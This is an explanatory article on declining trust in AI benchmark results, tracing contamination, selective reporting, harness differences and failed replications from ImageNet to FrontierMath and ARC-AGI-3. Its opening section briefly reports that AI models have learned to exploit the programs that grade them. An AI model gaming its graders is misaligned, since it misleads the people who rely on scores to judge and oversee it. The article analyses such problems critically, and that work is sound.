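# Loss of trust in AI benchmark results and the search for evidence of capability that is hard to dispute

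## What a benchmark score claims and what readers must take on trust

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems, puzzles or games. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, investors, journalists and regulators treat the scores as evidence of what the model can do. Many of them no longer accept the scores without question. Test questions have leaked into training data, outsiders have failed to reproduce announced results, a developer has reported a record score on a test it had funded, and models have learned to exploit the programs that grade them. Researchers and companies have since looked for evidence that is harder to dispute: solutions to open mathematical problems, proofs that a computer can check, outside tests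 with sealed questions, and graded samples of real work.

Benchmark results have affected funding as well as opinion. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, a speech benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed that the best AI systems of the day did no better than simple statistical methods, and the result contributed to a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and interest returned.

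### From the questions to the published number

To create a benchmark, someone writes or collects questions, usually with an answer key. A tester then picks a model, and a program gives it the questions and some instructions. A scorer, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each response is correct. If the model gets 410 of 500 questions right, its score is 82%. Someone then decides whether to publish the score. An error or a favourable choice at any of these steps can change the published result even if the model stays the same.

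A benchmark's questions can favour one model over another even when every question is sound. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions whose organisers kept only those that five chosen models had failed, which lowers those models' scores relative to any newer model's. In the extreme case, a test could contain only questions that one model solves and another fails, making the first look far better even if each model solves half of all questions of that kind. Questions can also be faulty or impossible, so some benchmark makers try them on people. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people solved each task in the final set.

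One product name can cover several models. Companies sell variants under the same name, update them, and keep others for internal use. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites his remark as an example of how companies game benchmarks.

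The test setup, which engineers often call the harness, is everything around the model during the test. It includes the wording of the prompts, the tools and memory available to the model, and the limits on time and computing.

A benchmark score depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one try, and that the tries are independent. Its chance of solving a given problem at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A tester who counts a problem as solved when any of five tries succeeds will therefore report about 83% for the same model that scores about 30% with a tester who allows only one try.

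Scoring rules differ too. Wohnig and colleagues complain that public benchmarks come with their own scripts and rules, which makes results hard to reproduce and compare. For example, ARC Prize counts tasks a model did not complete as wrong, according to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. A tester who left those tasks out of the average would report a higher score from the same run.

When a developer tests its own model, it controls most of this chain.

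| Link | Who controls it in a developer's own test | What an outsider can usually check |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The benchmark's makers write them; the developer picks the benchmarks and can read any public questions beforehand | The questions, if they are public, but rarely whether the training data included them |
| Model version | The developer | Whether the version on sale performs similarly |
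| Test setup | The developer | What the developer chooses to describe |
| Number of attempts | The developer | The stated number, but not any discarded runs |
| Scorer | The benchmark's makers usually set the rule; the developer applies it | The grading, if the developer releases the model's responses |
| Publication | The developer | Only what appears |

Human examinations have safeguards against this kind of conflict of interest. Bar exam candidates, for example, do not mark their own papers or sit the exam ten times and submit only the best attempt. Wohnig and colleagues observe that AI tests mostly lack proctors, identity checks and an appeals process, and that current norms often tolerate unlimited submissions and partial reporting.

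### Contamination, selective reporting, overfitting and construct validity

Four terms cover most of what goes wrong.

*Contamination* means the model had access to the test questions or answers, in training or during the test. A model that trained on a web page listing an exam's questions and solutions can score well by recalling the answers. Developers train models on trillions of words, many of them from the web, so this can happen without anyone intending it.

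*Selective reporting* means publishing only the favourable results from a larger set of runs, model variants or benchmarks. Suppose a developer builds ten variants of a model, each with a 60% chance of getting any question right, and tries them all on a test of 100 questions. Their scores will differ by chance, and the best will on average be about 67%. Although every score is accurate, publishing only the best one overstates the model's ability by about seven points.

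*Overfitting to a test* means that gains on the test do not carry over to new questions of the same kind. A model that solves 90% of a well-known set of algebra problems and 70% of newly written ones at the same level has overfitted. Contamination is one cause, but a developer can also cause overfitting by training the model on close imitations of the test questions, even if it never sees the questions themselves.

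*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A multiple-choice medical exam may test whether a model can recognise textbook facts, in which case a high score is weak evidence that the model can diagnose a patient who describes symptoms badly. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have long studied traits, such as intelligence, that they cannot measure directly. Benchmark makers have often neglected construct validity. In a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks, cited by Branford and Kraft, Bean and colleagues found that more than half used a contested definition of the ability being tested or did not define it at all, and slightly under half gave no argument or evidence that they measured it.

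Uncontaminated questions and complete, reproducible scores do not establish a benchmark's construct validity, which requires evidence that the scores are related to something outside the test.

### Goodhart's law

A measure that becomes a target stops measuring well. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. When nobody is trying to raise a benchmark score for its own sake, it rises mainly because models improve, so it tracks ability. Once the score itself brings rewards, developers have reason to look for easier ways to raise it than building a better model, such as using training material that resembles the test or a more favourable setup. Scores then rise faster than ability, and readers who see only the scores can't detect the gap.

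The rewards for a high score are large. Branford and Kraft write that a laboratory that beats the previous record gains praise, downloads, citations and public trust, and they describe benchmarks as an important marketing tool. The European Union's AI Act may add to the incentive, since it includes accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems. According to Wohnig and colleagues, companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks.

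Benchmark scores can mislead readers without any fraud. Branford and Kraft accept that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or even impossible to prove, and they attribute much of the harm to ordinary practices that each participant can defend. For example, an engineer who notices that a model does badly on a famous test and adds training data to fix the weakness is doing their job. The model may then improve at the underlying skill or only at the test, and readers can't tell which from the score.

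### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 100% and 70.3% on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article for the news site Paktechstan, correctly reports both scores.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games. The player is given no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by experiment. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, set a human standard by testing about 500 members of the public. It explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished. The score measures how efficiently a model plays against that standard rather than simply counting games won, so the percentages are easy to misread. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all of the games, yet OpenAI estimated from the official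 logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones.

The two setups differ in what information the model retains between moves. Current language models write a long stretch of private reasoning before they act. In ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model retains only the notes it selects. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the developer built for the model. These preserve the private reasoning between moves and condense a long history so the model can keep using it.

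OpenAI had drawn attention to the effect that summer. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official test, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the setup. The software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output text.

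The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of score. It ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort in each setup. The standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the adapter scores from 96.7% to 99.9%. The headline figures were the highest score in each setup, and they came from different effort levels.

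The 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra measures how well the model plays under the same minimal conditions as its competitors, with only its own notes to rely on. The 100% measures how well it plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. ARC Prize defends the standard conditions on the ground that a future general intelligence ought to cope with them. OpenAI defends testing with its memory features because its products keep the model's reasoning, and a test without that reasoning measures a model that customers do not use. The 100% is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use OpenAI's service. The standard figure is better for comparing companies, although identical conditions still favour models that happen to write good notes.

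The choice of setup even changes which model ranks first. In the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, according to Faisal, or 79%, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Either figure puts it well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per entry without naming the setup, has GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These are probably adapter scores, because the list gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon 97.46%, and Faisal reports 97.5% for that model with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

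### False, chosen, or misread

People who distrust a benchmark score may have any of three complaints in mind, and each calls for a different answer.

One possibility is that the score is false, meaning the model did not get it under the stated conditions. Independent replication, in which a party without a stake in the result runs the test again, can settle this. The case of Llama 4 shows that a score can also be attributed to the wrong model. If different models were used for different tests, a table that presents all the results as one model's scores is wrong, even though each figure may be accurate for the model that produced it.

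A score can also be accurate but selectively reported. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% in its opening lines. ARC Prize published the 62.7% alongside it the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that the graphs accompanying GPT-6.2 in November were "somewhat selected", but noted that readers could click through to the rest. Replication does not reveal this selection, because the chosen score will replicate. Readers need a list of everything the developer ran, which usually only the developer has. Private runs on public leaderboards raise the same problem.

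The last complaint is that the number is true but does not mean what somebody claims. The 92-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% reflects a change of setup as well as a change of model. In the standard setup the gain was 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. A more serious mistake is to treat a perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove this. It called the September result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of the work people hope to give these models has neither.

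## Hidden test sets, leaked questions and failed replications, up to 2024

Long before chatbots, researchers routinely used held-out test sets to avoid overestimating their models. They trained a model on some of their examples and kept the rest back until the end. A model that has only memorised its training examples does badly on ones it has never seen, so its score on the held-out examples is a fair estimate of how it will perform on new ones. Competitions also hid the answers. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests, publishes the test examples without their labels, and its server scores the predictions that contestants submit.

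A hidden test set gives a fair estimate of a model's performance only if nobody uses the answers to build the model, but every returned score reveals a little about those answers. Suppose the test consists of yes-or-no questions. A contestant submits a list of guesses, changes one from yes to no, and submits again. If the score rises, the right answer was no. With enough submissions, the contestant could work out the whole answer key without building a model. Ordinary development uses the same information more slowly. If an engineer tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score, the test answers have influenced which model was chosen, so its score is no longer a fair estimate.

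### Climbing a leaderboard with coin flips

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how quickly repeated submissions can inflate a leaderboard score. In a contest with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, an attacker who never looks at the data can submit random lists of answers. Each list gets about half the labels right, but by luck some do slightly better, typically about 50.6%. The attacker keeps these and takes a majority vote among them on every label. Because each kept list is right slightly more often than wrong, the vote is right more often than any one of them. After 1,000 submissions, the vote would score about 61% on the leaderboard but still 50% on fresh questions.

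The inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden labels, so quadrupling the submissions doubles it. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not prevent the attack, which works even if the scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points in this example. Kaggle protected its prizes by basing the final ranking on a separate set of labels not used for the public leaderboard.

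Blum and Hardt's remedy was to give contestants less feedback. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, handles each submission as follows:

1. The server computes the submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. It compares the result with the contestant's best published error rate so far.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than a set margin, the server publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin.
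4. Otherwise the server repeats the old best.

If the margin is one percentage point and a contestant's best error rate so far is 20%, the server still reports 20% for a new submission with an error rate of 19.6%, but reports 19% for one with an error rate of 18.7%. The random-guessing attack mostly fails because it relies on small lucky differences that the server no longer reveals.

The proof that this works is a counting argument. Error rates lie between 0 and 100%, so with a one-point margin the server can announce an improvement only about a hundred times, however many submissions arrive. Otherwise it repeats its previous reply. A contestant who bases each submission on earlier replies can therefore produce only a limited number of different sequences of submissions, and a large enough test set gives accurate scores for all of them at once. With k submissions and n test examples, the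 largest error on the leaderboard is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from a thousand submissions to a million raises that bound by about a quarter, while the inflation possible on Kaggle's leaderboard could grow about thirtyfold. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can reduce its error below the order of √(log k / n), so their method is fairly close to the best possible.

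The Ladder's drawback is that it hides small but real improvements. Blum and Hardt wrote a version that calculates the margin from how much a new submission's errors differ from those of the previous best, so that nobody has to guess it. They tried it on 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, apart from a few swaps in the top ten that were not statistically significant.

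That contest had shown little overfitting to begin with. Blum and Hardt suggested that this was because contestants who use the score only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. The guarantee weakens when a contestant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) described a new attack on the existing leaderboard algorithms, along with an improved algorithm.

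### Baidu and the ImageNet server, 2015

When Blum and Hardt finished their paper in February 2015, a team at the Chinese search company Baidu was already using multiple accounts on the test server for ImageNet, the image classification benchmark. ImageNet (2015) reported in a notice dated June 2 that the team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November and mid-May, including more than 40 times in five days in March. The organisers' limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

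Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%. The Register (2015) gave Google's as 4.8% and Microsoft's as 4.94%. On a test of 100,000 images, Baidu's lead over Google was about 220 images. The organisers explained that extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many similar models and use the test scores to decide what to develop next. If 200 equally good models made unrelated mistakes, the best would beat the average by about 0.18 points by luck alone, which is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead. Variants of one system share many mistakes, so the true effect of luck was probably smaller.

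The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it not to use the server or enter the competition for 12 months. The team's head apologised for what he called a mistake, but after an inquiry Baidu (2015) wrote in a letter to staff, reposted on a forum, that the team's leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. The company then dismissed the scientist it held responsible, without publicly giving a name, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*.

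The server had computed the scores correctly. A reader of Baidu's paper could not have known how many attempts Baidu had made to get its best score, and the organisers found out only because they kept the server's records.

### A new test set for ImageNet, 2019

Limits on submissions could not reverse the effects of reusing the same test set for years. By the late 2010s, researchers had been adjusting image classifiers to the same ImageNet pictures for almost a decade, and nobody knew how much of the apparent progress was overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set to find out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

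"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) describes an attempt to recreate the ImageNet test set by following the original method as closely as possible. The researchers took photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site the ImageNet team had used, and chose images uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They hired workers on the same online labour market, gave them the same labelling instructions, and drew 10,000 images from those the workers had approved. They also assembled 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark. They then ran models from about ten years of research on the old and new tests.

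Every model did worse on the new images, and on ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the highest original score went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues compared the loss to about five years of progress in the field.

They considered three explanations: chance, overfitting through repeated use of the old test, and new images that were slightly harder despite the matching. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one point in either direction. Distinguishing overfitting from harder images requires scores from a series of models, not just one. Later models came out of more rounds of adjustment against the old test, so if overfitting were the cause, the newest models would have lost the most.

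They lost the least. The relation between the scores was close to a straight line:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a model that scored 60% on the old test gets about 46% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% gets about 69%, so a 20-point lead grows to about 22 points. The order of the models barely changed, and the small changes near the top were among models with almost equal scores. Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, which is strong evidence that difficulty caused most of the drop.

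A decade of competition on ImageNet had produced real improvement, but accuracy scores depended heavily on small choices about which pictures to include, so claims that a model had passed human accuracy were fragile. The ranking of models changed much less than the scores. Quanta Magazine reported in 2026 that Hardt had since studied why benchmarks drove progress despite their faults.

### Contamination in language models

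ImageNet's organisers kept the test answers hidden on a server. The makers of many language model benchmarks publish both questions and answers online, so they can end up in training data. Limiting submissions does not prevent this. Researchers have developed several ways to detect the contamination.

The simplest way to check for leaked questions is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a common precaution in which developers delete training documents that share too many runs of words with a benchmark. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, includes this question: "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week." The solver must say how many pages James writes in a year.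 A word search would find a web page that copied the question, but it would miss a French translation or a version in which Anna sends reports to clients. Developers can catch some of these by comparing numerical representations of each text's meaning, but then they must decide when a similar problem is a copy rather than legitimate practice. Outsiders can rarely run either search, because few companies release their training data.

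Membership tests work from the model instead. They estimate whether a particular text was in the training data from how the model responds to it. A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of text, and it tends to give higher probabilities to passages it has trained on. The tester feeds in the question piece by piece and averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | the text before xᵢ)

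Here xᵢ is a piece of the text and c is the number of characters; dividing by c makes long and short questions comparable. An unusually high average for the question about James suggests that it was in the model's training data. The evidence is indirect, because a question can also be predictable if it resembles thousands of others. In 2024, Xu and colleagues proposed a related check that compares the original wording with rewritten versions. A model that solves the question about James but fails when the same sum involves Anna's reports may have memorized the original. This check needs only the model's answers, while the probability test needs its probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

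Testers can also check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions written before and after its training data end. If the data end in June, the model cannot have trained on questions written in July. Suppose it solves 60% of the problems in a monthly programming contest up to June and 25% afterwards. A sudden drop at the cutoff points to contamination, while a gradual decline might mean that the contest was getting harder. The method depends on an accurate cutoff date, and developers often train models further on newer material after the main training run. A model that can search the web during the test may also find answers to questions written after the cutoff.

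The most direct method is to write a new version of the test, with different questions of the same kind and difficulty, and see whether the score falls. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues did a version of this that takes less work, turning questions into templates and filling in new numbers each time so that no exact question appeared twice. Zhang and colleagues point out that new numbers cover only a small part of what a new question could ask. Writing entirely new questions covers more but takes more work, and the new test may be harder than the old one, which is the problem Recht's team ran into.

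### GSM1k: a twin for a school arithmetic test

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI created GSM1k, a new set of questions designed to match GSM8K. Scale paid people about $180,000 in total to write, solve and check the questions, and forbade them to use language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and produced new ones with a specified number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Scale discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. Scale cut these to 1,205 so that the magnitudes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because models had struggled more with large numbers.

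The team put much of its effort into showing that the new test was as hard as GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Annotators rewarded according to how many problems they solved averaged 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, which could not have included GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests. If anything, the new test was slightly easier, so difficulty was unlikely to explain a lower score on it.

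| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Almost every size and release of the Phi and Mistral models lost points. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost almost nothing. This pattern across families is better evidence than any one model's loss, because the size of the loss depended on the prompt. With the standard prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2 points and an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 0.5. With an alternative prompt, they lost 2.3 and 3.5 points respectively.

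The overfitted models seem to have done more than memorise answers, since Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, about as many as a model more than 25 times its size. The results also do not prove that the leading companies had kept GSM8K out of their training data. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that strong models learn enough arithmetic to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

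The team also ran the kind of membership test described above. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K questions tended to lose more points on the twin, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but did not assign the old questions an especially high probability. The Llemma models did, yet their scores barely dropped, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data. A small leak therefore does not always inflate a score, and other things can inflate it too. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers may have collected training problems similar to the benchmark's, or used GSM8K scores to choose among versions of a model, as ImageNet researchers had done for years with their own test set.

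Air Street Press, an investment firm's newsletter, reported in September 2024 that a similar exercise by researchers at xAI had also pointed to overfitting in Alibaba's Qwen models. Secret test sets are useful only for a limited time. To test commercial models, Scale had to send its questions to the companies that ran the models, so it kept a few in reserve in case the others leaked. It promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%, because it expected school arithmetic to be too easy by then to tell models apart.

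### Reflection 70B, September 2024

The best-known failed replication of the period also involved GSM8K. On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the small startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B and called it "the world's top open-source model". He had adapted it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a method meant to teach a model to check and correct its own reasoning. Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* quotes the claim that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested". Shumer also said he had used a standard tool to check for overlap between the training data and the tests.

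Shumer's reported score of 99.2% on GSM8K looked suspicious from the start because some answers in the benchmark's key are wrong. DailyAI noted that a model could score above 99% only by giving the same wrong answers.

Anyone could download Reflection, so outsiders could test it immediately. On September 7 the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that it had scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. That was well below the score of Llama 3.1 70B, the model Reflection was supposed to improve on. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong in uploading the files, and he gave selected testers access to a version on a private server. Artificial Analysis found that this version did better, but not as well as Shumer had claimed. The company cautioned that it could not verify "exactly what we were testing" (VentureBeat, 2024).

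HyperWrite then uploaded new files, which performed much worse than the private version (The Decoder, 2024). Users also found signs that the private service was sometimes passing questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some accused Shumer of fraud. On September 10 Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and run the private service, denied using any other company's model and said he had been unable to reproduce the scores he had given Shumer.

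About a month after the launch, Chaudhary published the model, its training data and the test code, along with new results. He explained that a bug in how the original test code handled responses from an outside service had inflated the scores on MATH and GSM8K. VentureBeat published both the original and the new scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Claimed in September | Chaudhary's new run |
|---|---|---|---|
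| MMLU | Academic subjects, multiple choice | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.13% | 87.63% |

The four-point drop on GSM8K meant about six times as many wrong answers, up from 0.8% to 4.8%. The new run was weaker evidence than an outside replication because Chaudhary had a stake in the outcome. Sceptics asked why it had taken a month to release the right files, and one pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model to fit the explanation. Even a successful rerun of the October files could not show that they contained the model that produced the September scores.

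Artificial Analysis contradicted HyperWrite's main claim within two days, which was possible only because HyperWrite had released the model. When a model runs only on the developer's server, testers have to trust the developer about which model is answering. Large developers mostly did better than HyperWrite when outsiders checked their figures. The research group Epoch AI later compared leading developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA, with results from its own runs and found that most were close.

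Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, explained in response to the affair that a developer could easily raise scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval by training on paraphrased test questions, or on newly generated questions that resembled them. He recommended private tests run by third parties, or the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models without knowing which models wrote them.

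### Fraud and questionable research practices

A benchmark result is fraudulent if someone invents the score or knowingly gives a false account of how the model got it. The published evidence is not enough to tell whether that happened with Reflection 70B. Training on paraphrased test questions to raise a score would be dishonest if the developer hid it, but many other practices inflate scores without anyone lying. Psychologists call these *questionable research practices*, and there are many opportunities for them in AI testing.

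Developers can inflate benchmark scores by accident. A developer may train a new model on text that an older model wrote, without knowing that the older model had memorised a test. A company may train on its users' conversations, which include benchmark questions that users pasted in. An engineer may adjust a model after seeing its test score and then report the next score on the same test as if it were the first.

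Others involve a choice made after seeing the results. A developer can try several prompts and report the best, or spend weeks tuning its own model while running a competitor's on default settings. In the GSM1k experiments, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the alternative, perhaps because the scorer rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. Someone who wanted this model to look weak in a comparison could truthfully report the lower figure.

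Whether someone broke a rule is a poor way to tell fraud from bad habits. Baidu's team broke a written limit, but its scores were real. Choosing a model's final version by its GSM8K score broke no rule, although it can inflate the result in much the same way.

Outside replication can expose an invented score, and a complete list of runs can expose selective reporting. Neither fully deals with contamination, because a contaminated model will get the same high score when an outsider repeats the test. To rule out contamination by inspection, the outsider would need the training data, which most companies keep secret to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims.

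## Undisclosed funding and private test runs, December 2024 to 2025

Benchmark makers can guard against contamination by keeping their questions secret, even when outsiders cannot inspect training data. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems announced in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, so a model could not have picked up the answers from the web. But secrecy works only if no developer has a copy, and OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions.

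Over the next few months, critics of benchmark results turned from leaked questions to the conduct of developers. They asked who had paid for a test, whether a company was selling the same model it had tested, and how many other test runs it had not disclosed.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20, 2024, with a FrontierMath score of just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reported that other models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, scored less than 2%.

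A few hours before the o3 presentation, Epoch posted a revised version of its FrontierMath paper that disclosed OpenAI's support. The controversy began in January, with a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to Fortune, an Epoch contractor complained in the post that mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known about the connection. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from announcing the connection earlier.

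Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch reserves for checking scores. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had asked to name OpenAI before the November launch but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract did not prevent Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was funding the work, but many of them did not know.

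Besiroglu had written that OpenAI had not seen the holdout set and that the set allowed Epoch to verify results independently. But Epoch explained in a fuller statement that it was still finalising the set, which would have 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. Epoch therefore had not used the set to check the December score. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test on the holdout set.

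Even a finished holdout of 50 problems can detect only severe contamination. Suppose a model had trained on the solutions to the other 250 problems and scored 25% on those but 20% on the holdout. It would have solved 10 holdout problems instead of the 12 or 13 expected at 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A score of 10%, or five correct answers, would be much harder to attribute to chance.

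OpenAI could have misused its access by training o3 on the solutions. Besiroglu said a verbal agreement ruled this out, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. A developer could also test many versions of a model on the problems, without training on them, and keep the one that scored best, as ImageNet researchers had done with their test set. Companies without access to the problems could do neither. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI did either, but readers had to rely on an unwritten agreement between a company and an organisation it was paying. Sealed evaluation, in which the developer never sees the questions, would have made that agreement unnecessary.

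### Epoch's measurement of the released o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and it scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates that result to April 18. Most people remembered only the figure above 25% that OpenAI had announced in December, but BusinessGhana pointed out that the December figures had included a lower score that matched Epoch's. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had also said in December that the higher figure came from internal runs with very generous computing settings.

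The gap could have had an innocent explanation. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own benchmark, said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. Epoch suggested that OpenAI may have used more computing power or better software around the model.

Epoch also noted that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while its own test used 290. This difference can explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all of the smaller one, and o3 failed every added problem, it would still have scored about 16%. Chance is not enough to explain the remaining gap either, since the standard error of a 10% score on 290 problems is less than two percentage points. A different model or a larger computing budget must explain much of it, unless the December score was contaminated.

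The April result is some evidence against the simplest form of contamination. OpenAI had the answers to most of the questions in Epoch's test, so the released o3 should have done well if OpenAI had trained it to recall them. Instead, it got nine out of ten wrong. However, Epoch did not test the December version, and OpenAI never put that version on sale, so outsiders could not establish how it had reached 25%.

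Epoch's published data, which Our World in Data reproduces, now includes a notice that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch has made 12 of the 350 problems public, including two from a harder group called Tier 4, and normally reports scores on the private ones. It later started FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems, so that no sponsor could have the solutions.

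### Grok 3 and unequal numbers of attempts

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025 with a chart of scores on AIME 2025, a competition exam for American high school students. In the chart, two versions of Grok 3 beat o3-mini-high, OpenAI's best available reasoning model. OpenAI employees objected that the Grok scores used 64 attempts at each question, while the score for o3-mini-high used one. On a single attempt, both versions of Grok 3 did worse than OpenAI's model. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those had compared OpenAI's models with one another.

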